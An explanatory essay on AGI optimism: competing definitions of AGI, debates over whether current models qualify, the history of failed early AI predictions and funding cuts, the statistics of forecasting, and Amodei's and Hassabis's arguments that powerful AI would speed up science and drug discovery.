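# Optimism about artificial general intelligence: why many expect it soon, what drives the belief, and the evidence for and against

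## What "artificial general intelligence" means and what is claimed about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, not just one, such as chess. Several of the largest AI companies treat building it as their purpose, and many researchers and investors expect it within a few years. AGI optimism is the view that AGI is achievable, near, and worth making the main goal of AI research. People dispute all three claims, and much of the disagreement arises because definitions of AGI differ widely in how capable a system must be.

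### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the present optimism concerns large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often billions. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every "token", which is a word or part of one). The training program then computes an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually followed. If the text is "the capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the error is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. With a probability of 0.9, the error would be about 0.11. The program shifts all the adjustable values slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over trillions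 of words.

A network trained only in this way continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This last kind of training reinforces whatever chains of reasoning ended in a correct result.

All of this takes compute, the calculation used to train or run a model. Companies pay for it during training and again whenever somebody uses the model. The running cost matters because some definitions of AGI include a price.

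A model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent, which can take many steps with tools without a person directing each one, by putting a program called a harness around it. The model writes a command, such as a search or code to run. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task is done.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public played the games to set a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In a harness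 that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, it scored up to 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that the best score is close to the maximum. The gap between the two results shows that a benchmark score depends on the harness as well as the model.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud wrote that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence could set off a new arms race. He used the phrase to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation.

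The phrase spread through a book on broadly capable AI that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls struggling for a title in about 2002. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book was published under that name in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but it implied that everything else was weak, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel was not entirely happy with "general" either, since every real system is better at some problems than at others.

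At first, only a small group used the term AGI, and their work was unfashionable in the field. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, dates the revival of interest to the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI began using the term, first as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass people, and later in their marketing. OpenAI has since put less emphasis on the term. Its charter mentions AGI twelve times, while *Our principles* (2026), a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentions it twice. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

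### Three definitions

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and an agreement with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that "economically valuable" hides a value judgement, because wages, regulation and institutions decide which work counts. "Smarter" seems an even worse yardstick, and Johnson asked which humans it referred to and what the systems would be smarter at.

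Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether such machines could be built, not whether anyone had adopted them. They asked other participants when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, and the typical answer was more than sixty years later, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, which is a reason to read any forecast alongside the exact question asked.

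The third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The baseline is how professionals performed in 2025, so the threshold does not rise if people improve by using AI.

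| | OpenAI's charter | HLMI | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of work | Most economically valuable work | Every task | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Whom it must beat | "Humans" | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Physical work | Not specified | Included | Excluded |
| Cost limit | None | Below the human cost | Five times the human cost |
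| Must be on sale | Not specified | No | Yes |

Suppose a company sells a system that does 95% of the desk work of accountants, lawyers, programmers and everyone else who works mainly at a screen, and does it better than nine in ten of them. Using it costs $300 for a job that a person would do for $100. The system is AGI by the LEAP definition, which would allow a cost of up to $500 for that job. It fails the HLMI definition on price, because it would have to cost less than $100, and on scope, because it has no body and cannot install the wiring in a new house, one of the tasks on which Grace and colleagues asked for forecasts. Whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on whether desk work amounts to "most" economically valuable work, which the charter does not specify.

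The price condition already matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that paying for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best model, is not justified for many tasks. Other definitions leave out the workplace. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The imaginary office system might well fail this definition if it needed a million worked examples to learn what a trainee learns in a week.

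### Whether it is already here

In December 2026 the best public models can operate a computer, write and run software, and carry out research tasks with many steps. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first across its benchmarks, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and then Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The models' abilities are uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said a stronger internal model generated the proof, which had yet to be independently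 checked when the AGI Society wrote about it that month. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including both leaders, real office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group would expect of an employee.

Some people conclude from such systems that AGI has arrived. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize, whose benchmark Brockman had celebrated as saturated, declined to call the model AGI. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

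More careful arguments for the same conclusion separate generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could be asked about almost anything. In Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues along these lines that predicting the next word well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language also gains an open-ended range of abilities. On this view, AGI arrived several years ago. In people, however, language is a separate faculty, and patients who lose it to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division.

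Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar verdict in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by holding machines to the same standard as individual people. No person knows everything or is free of false memories, so general intelligence cannot require perfect knowledge or reliability. They sort the evidence into tiers. Erika Johnson, reporting on the argument for the University of California, describes the lowest as adequate conversation, the next as expert performance (olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields) and the highest as revolutionary discoveries, which hardly anyone makes. Chen and colleagues hold that current models have cleared the first two tiers and that this is enough to count as general intelligence.

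Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet to learn what it knows. Bach is criticizing how a system learns, while Chen and colleagues look at what it can do once trained, so both can be right. But even if one accepts the tiers in full, they are little evidence of whether a model can hold down a job, which is the focus of the charter and the LEAP panel. The claim that AGI is here is defensible if it refers to breadth, but so far it is hard to reconcile with Hong's results if it refers to work.

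### Three claims that can come apart

AGI optimism combines three claims: that AGI is possible, that it is near, and that it will solve most other problems and should therefore be the main goal. The second claim implies the first, but the claims are otherwise independent and require different kinds of evidence.

The claim that AGI is possible has a weak form, that some machine could one day match people, and a strong form, that the present kind of machine will. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, holds the strong form. In a spring 2026 interview with Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that the question of how far text models can go is settled and that "it is going to go to AGI".

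A claim that AGI is near means little without a definition of AGI. Someone can also think AGI is possible without thinking it is near. The median expert in the LEAP survey holds roughly this view, giving AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 but expecting it around 2050 if it does arrive.

The claim that AGI will solve other problems needs evidence about politics and institutions as much as about machines. Altman's *Our principles* ties OpenAI's huge purchases of compute to a belief in "universal prosperity", expected to come largely from new science. The AI Now Institute argues that a lack of political will and international cooperation holds up progress on climate change, for example, and that a more capable machine does not supply either. Gubrud, who thought in 1997 that AGI might come within the first few decades of this century, expected it to bring economic upheaval and perhaps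 war.

AGI might be a poor target for research even if it would do a great deal of good. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the shared word gives researchers an illusion of agreement about what they are trying to build, and that the field would choose better if it pursued several specific goals. Most of their argument would hold even if AGI were a year away.

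## Early predictions that machines would soon match people, and why they failed

In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of AI research expected general machine intelligence within a decade or two. Critics of AGI optimism often cite these failed predictions. How much they count against present forecasts depends on what the founders had built, why they thought it would lead to general intelligence, and what obstacles they met.

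### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College studying "artificial intelligence", a term usually traced to this project. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and they expected "a significant advance" on at least one such problem over the summer. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too small and slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing machines.

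The 1955 Dartmouth proposal sets no date for human-level AI, and the people who wrote it were about as expert as anyone could be. Nathaniel Rochester had designed the IBM 701, one of the first mass-produced computers, Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve cells, and Claude Shannon had founded information theory. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues that their confidence would have looked reasonable at the time. They had a record of building working machines from simple models of complicated problems. Computers already did calculations that only highly skilled people could do, and there was no particular reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be harder. But the IBM 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected it to think had to assume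 that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for thinking.

John McCarthy, the fourth author, said in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than they had thought. The remark appears in Muehlhauser (2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that traced many early forecasts to their original sources.

### Four predictions for 1967

The best-known dated predictions come from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. Simon presented them in a banquet speech to operations researchers in November 1957, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines that Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints long passages. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found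 beautiful. He also predicted that within that time most theories in psychology would be expressed as computer programs "or of qualitative statements", an alternative that makes this prediction hard to score. Simon expected machines eventually to handle the whole range of problems that people do, but gave no date more specific than "in a visible future".

Simon and Newell had some evidence for their predictions. With J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in basic logic by applying chains of axioms, using rules of thumb to choose what to try. Minsky recalled in a 1990 interview with WGBH that one of its proofs was better than Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's. Other programs could play a fair game of checkers, design small electric motors to a customer's specifications, or learn to tell the letters O and A apart.

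Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few", but thought they had removed a limit on what computers could do in principle. Until then, computers had solved problems for which somebody could write down an exact procedure, and most problems managers face are not like that. If human intuition is a set of rules of thumb that guide a search, and a program can follow such rules, it seems to follow that more rules and faster machines will solve the remaining problems.

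The number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. A chess player typically has about 30 possible moves, and the opponent has about 30 replies, so there are 900 continuations after one move each and 729 million after three. Each further pair of moves multiplies the work by 900, so a computer 900 times as fast can search only one more move by each side. Rules of thumb help by discarding most branches. A program that considers 5 moves at each turn instead of 30 has only 15,625 continuations to examine after three moves each, but it has 244 million after six, and it may have discarded the best move at the start. Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving* describes the same problem in the Logic Theorist, which proved a few simple theorems before its searches became far too slow. Newell spent much of the next three decades trying to overcome the inflexibility of these early programs, according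 to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024).

Some people saw the problem at once. A chess player quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* had read about the program behind the chess prediction and laughed, explaining, "I knew too much about chess".

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by around the same time programs had composed passable music and proved new theorems. The predictions therefore came true after about forty years instead of ten. The more serious mistake was to believe that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding human thought, as many early researchers did, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. Deep Blue won by searching very fast on a machine vastly more powerful than any in 1957, and its victory brought nobody much closer to a machine that could do an office job.

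### Longer forecasts and a disputed quotation

Simon's other famous forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and thinks it sounds more extreme out of context. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, in operating machines such as earth-movers, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services. He therefore probably wasn't predicting what surveys now call high-level machine intelligence, which must be cheaper than people as well as better. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines are also able to do, so the forecast, read literally, was still that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980, and it was wrong.

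The mathematician I. J. Good made more explicit predictions, several of which Muehlhauser collects. In 1959 Good gave 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", for a really useful artificial brain, or between 13 and 30 years. In 1962 Good predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 Good expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 16 years later than the 1962 forecast.

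Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The article was about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a block on a platform, push a ramp into place, drive up it and push the block off. Colleagues Darrach consulted thought Minsky's timetable wishful and said they would need 15 years.

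Minsky denied having said the words quoted in 1970, and there are good reasons to distrust Darrach's article. Muehlhauser notes that Darrach misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot, suitably equipped, could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said the team never demonstrated anything to Darrach because it was changing computers throughout his visit. Minsky later claimed that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could not find him endorsing that range before 1981. The 1970 quotation is best left out of the evidence. The 1967 forecast is undisputed, and it failed if a generation is about thirty years.

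### Why easy things were hard

Around 1960 Minsky's student James Slagle wrote a program that solved the symbolic integration problems of first-year calculus. It had about a hundred rules, some for calculus, some for school algebra and some for telling when an attempt was getting too complicated to pursue. In the WGBH interview Minsky recalled that the program got an A on an MIT exam. Understanding a simple children's story was far harder. The word "take" alone has forty or fifty dictionary entries, and the reader has to know about space, time, greed and fear to choose between them. Minsky guessed that talking to a small child might require a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge of many kinds.

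The founders of AI judged how hard a task would be for machines by how hard it is for people. People admire skill at calculus but take walking, recognising a face and following a story for granted, because everybody can do them. Minsky suggested that these ordinary skills evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while whatever separates people from chimpanzees evolved in only a few million. Researchers call this mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines Moravec's paradox.

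Programmers also had to specify how a task was done before a machine could do it, but people who recognise a pattern often cannot explain how, as Burck (1964) reported in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*. Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, was already cautious by 1961. In a panel discussion that Muehlhauser reproduces, Shannon suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which many parts work at once and no single part has an easily described job. This describes a neural network fairly well. But the simulated networks of the time had at most a few thousand cells, and in 1963 Shannon expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two.

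### Funding and the reports that cut it

Governments paid for much of the early work. By 1964, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had supported machine translation for about a decade. That year, the National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee called ALPAC to advise them, with John Pierce of Bell Labs as chairman. Three years earlier, Pierce had asked "Will I live so long?" when McCarthy and Minsky tried to win him over to their view of AI's prospects.

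Pierce (1965) defined machine translation as turning text in one language into useful text in another without a human translator or editor. By that standard, nobody had translated general scientific text by machine, and nobody was about to. Pierce cited as evidence a Georgetown University project that had been running for eight years. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) also questioned whether the government needed machine translation. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered for work and no requests for a full-time one. A scientist could also learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less.

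Pierce wanted basic research on language using computers to continue, at $2.5 million to $3 million a year, and warned that small-scale experiments had been "seriously deceptive". But Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years. By the time Nelson (1967) covered the report in *Science*, only a few American institutions had machine translation projects.

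As applications for AI grants grew in Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. Lighthill's two-month survey, published with replies from people in the field in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, mainly building robots. Lighthill saw respectable progress in automation and the brain models, though less than people had expected, but found the bridge more disappointing still and saw little reason to fund it. Because the bridge held AI together as a subject, this criticism applied to the whole field. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

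The fall was less widespread than people often suppose. Some of the histories Muehlhauser consulted date the start of an "AI winter" to around 1973, when the US defence research agency, DARPA, also reduced its support. But the computer scientist Nils Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

The boom of the 1980s was larger and had a different aim. Companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists in a narrow field. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about a billion dollars from 1983 to 1993. Before adjusting for inflation, that was very roughly thirty times as much per year as Pierce had recommended for language research.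 Its managers hoped for machine intelligence, but they organised much of the work around specific military systems, such as a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for pilots.

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about useful narrow systems, and that few experts after 1973 spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where senior figures warned their colleagues against overselling. Patrick Winston of MIT had explained in 1982 that when money was hard to get, researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

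Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, connects the Lighthill affair with the present debate over whether AI is a financial bubble. The comparison is fair financially, but a funding collapse is poor evidence about what machines can eventually do. American funding for neural networks also nearly disappeared after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had severe limits. Neural networks and machine translation were among the research areas that suffered most in this period, yet today's large language models are neural networks that can translate.

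### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tried to study the record of predictions systematically. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, so "between 2020 and 2045" became 2032, and the stated year if someone gave it a 50% probability. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about AI slightly below or above human level. Armstrong and Sotala then labelled 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert.

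The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected lifespan.

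Armstrong and Sotala showed that experts and non-experts give similar predictions, and that experts disagree widely among themselves, so most of the experts must be far off. People often cite the study for the claim that experts predict no better than anyone else, but most of the dates had not yet come, so nobody could compare accuracy. Armstrong and Sotala allow that the experts might still turn out to be more accurate. They also had a reason to expect poor predictions, because experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had that feedback.

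The data have problems too. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from a version of the collection and found that about 70% came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews one blogger conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser puts the remainder at 29, but 19 would fit the total.) The people who assembled the collection had ties to those futurists and may have included the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. Only three forecasts dated from 1971 to 1992. The popular belief that experts have predicted human-level AI every few years since the 1950s is therefore based on very few experts for the first four decades.

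People who publish a date may also be more optimistic than colleagues who do not. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists supports this. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. The largest group put it after 2022, which was a good answer on any demanding definition. Muehlhauser believes that someone who spent less than 15 hours looking into the field in the 1960s, mostly with optimists like Simon and Minsky, could easily have come to share their optimism, but that someone who spent more than 40 hours would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

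### Does past failure count against present forecasts?

The failed predictions are weaker evidence against current ones than their number suggests, because the failures were not independent. A single fact, that nobody had built a human-level machine by 2012, falsified all fifteen of the failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted. If a hundred more people had predicted 1980, that would not make 2030 any less likely. When a technology takes longer than its enthusiasts hope, every forecast that comes due before it arrives will fail. In 1996, Simon's chess prediction was nearly thirty years overdue, and Deep Blue beat the world champion the following year.

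The record supports a low starting estimate, and Laplace's rule of succession can put a number on it. For someone who knows only that *n* attempts have failed, and who treats all attempts as alike, the rule gives the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts as *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If each of the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop counts as one failed attempt, the chance of AGI is 5/76, or about 7%, in the next five years and 20/91, or about 22%, in the next twenty. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that every year has the same chance of success. If attempts are measured by research effort instead, and the next five years bring as much of it as the previous seventy combined, then *m* equals *n* and the chance is about a half. The base rate therefore rules out near-certainty that AGI is close, but it does not show that AGI is far off.

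The failure of these early predictions is also a reason to discount confident forecasts. Conversable Economist suggests that the most expert people in a field may be so excited by its advances that they understate the difficulties, but concedes that the optimism of 1957 does not prove later optimism unfounded. Armstrong and Sotala recommend much wider uncertainty around any predicted date, which means allowing for earlier years as well as later ones.

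Some of the early obstacles are gone. Programmers no longer have to write down a hundred thousand everyday facts, about things such as boats and greed, because language models learn them from text. These models can also follow a children's story easily. Computers are also much faster. In 1961 Minsky thought it just possible that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, and a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Forecasters now get more feedback than the field's founders did, since they can check short-range predictions against benchmark results.

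Whether these differences are enough depends on what is still missing. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which yields to money and hard work, from "insight", which needs an idea that nobody has had yet, such as one that would prove the Riemann hypothesis. People can predict grind fairly well but can hardly predict insight at all. The founders thought they were facing grind. By 1977 McCarthy had decided that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Present optimists think researchers have already had most of the necessary insights. If they are right, the failures of the 1960s are only weak evidence against their predictions.

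They could still be repeating the founders' other mistake, which was to see machines do things that people find very hard and assume the rest would be easier. The best current models get nearly full marks on very hard mathematics but are still worse than a good employee at office tasks. Minsky described the same kind of unevenness, although the gap between research mathematics and office work is much narrower than the one between calculus and a nursery rhyme.

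## The promise that general AI will solve other problems, and the case against it as a research goal

Like I. J. Good in 1962, today's AGI optimists expect machines to take over the hardest problems of science, and this is one of their main reasons for putting AGI ahead of other research. If a machine can do any intellectual work, it can work on disease, poverty and energy, so building it first might be the quickest way to solve all of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who used to work in biology and neuroscience, makes this argument most fully in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024).

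### Amodei's argument

Amodei finds the term AGI imprecise and loaded with science-fiction baggage, so he writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots, laboratory equipment or people. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together, each roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition of powerful AI sets a higher standard than the LEAP panel's definition of AGI.

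Amodei expects such a country's achievements to fall between two extremes. He thinks it could not solve everything within days, because experiments and construction take time. But he also finds it implausible that it would add very little, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much sooner. To estimate what it could achieve, he borrows the economic concept of marginal return, which is what one more unit of an input adds when the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei proposes treating intelligence as an input in the same way, and asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

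Amodei lists five things that can limit how much greater intelligence helps. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have produced results. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict them only slightly further ahead. Legislation, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do, and the laws of physics set further limits. Amodei expects intelligence to get round some of these obstacles eventually, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

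Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology because a few discoveries drive most of the progress. He estimates that there is about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these account for more than half of all progress. One example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which uses part of a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Because the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and many of the projects had little money, Amodei concludes that talent limits the rate of discovery more than equipment or luck does. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

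He guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, bringing 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in one year, because some discoveries build on others and every round of experiments takes a minimum time.

The whole forecast depends on this tenfold figure, and the evidence for it is weak. The history of CRISPR shows that somebody could have had a good idea earlier, but a list of successes leaves out the ideas that looked just as promising and failed in the laboratory. If most promising ideas fail, having ten times as many mainly means more experiments waiting to be run. Amodei answers that the AI would do everything biologists do, including choosing, designing and running the experiments, so it would waste fewer of them. That would help, but nobody knows how much.

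Some of his predictions also exceed what a century of progress at the present rate would achieve. He thinks reductions of 95% or more in cancer deaths are possible, and notes that the death rate has been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, it would fall by 87% in a hundred years. He also suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150 years, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, and that slowing ageing would require quite different methods.

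Amodei is less confident about AI's benefits outside medicine. He describes 20% annual economic growth in poor countries as a "dream scenario", because corruption and weak institutions hold back growth and AI does not remove them. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance peace or democracy, since it can help both sides of a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. His essay therefore supports a much narrower claim than that AGI will solve every problem.

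### Solving intelligence first

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes the plan as solving intelligence and then solving everything else. He repeated this in an October 2026 interview covered by 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He values AGI mainly because it would speed up science, and fundamental physics is one of the first things he would like to use it for. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In June he expected it in three to five years, but by October he expected it in two to three.

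Hassabis has since given up the daily management of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, partly to spend more time on drug research. In a talk at MIT, broadcast on 3 December and reported in Chinese by 虎嗅网 (*诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈*, 2026), he still thought AGI might be only a few years away, but said that present systems make mistakes on basic questions and cannot come up with a conjecture as original as the Riemann hypothesis. He expects breakthroughs to come first in mathematics and other fields where people can check an answer quickly. In the physical sciences, someone still has to do the experiment, so "everything else" would follow at very different speeds, with medicine among the slower parts.

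### A new drug, step by step

Hassabis founded the drug company Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn DeepMind's work on proteins into medicines, which makes it a good test of the promise. A new drug typically takes ten years and billions of dollars to develop, and more than 90% of attempts fail, according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026). More intelligence helps some stages of drug development much more than others.

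Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. An AI that has read the whole literature may find connections that people have missed, but often the necessary facts are not in the literature. For example, researchers have linked the protein beta-amyloid to Alzheimer's disease but still do not know exactly what causes the disease.

Next they look for a molecule that attaches to the target and changes what it does. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible small molecules. Drug companies traditionally use machines to test a library of between 100,000 and a billion of them, which takes months or years. Even a billion is only one part in 10⁵¹ of the total. AI can do much of this search on a computer. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with small molecules. *Isomorphic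 Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) explains that chemists also need to know how tightly a molecule will bind before they spend money on making it. Isomorphic's design engine, IsoDDE, estimates this. 澎湃新闻 reports that it is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest protein-molecule combinations, and it finishes in days a search that used to take years.

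A molecule that binds well may still be useless if it is poisonous, does not dissolve or cannot get into cells. Chemists usually spend years adjusting a molecule to balance these properties. IsoDDE takes them into account while it designs the molecule. Laboratory tests have confirmed that some of its designs work and have revealed places on proteins where nobody knew a drug could attach.

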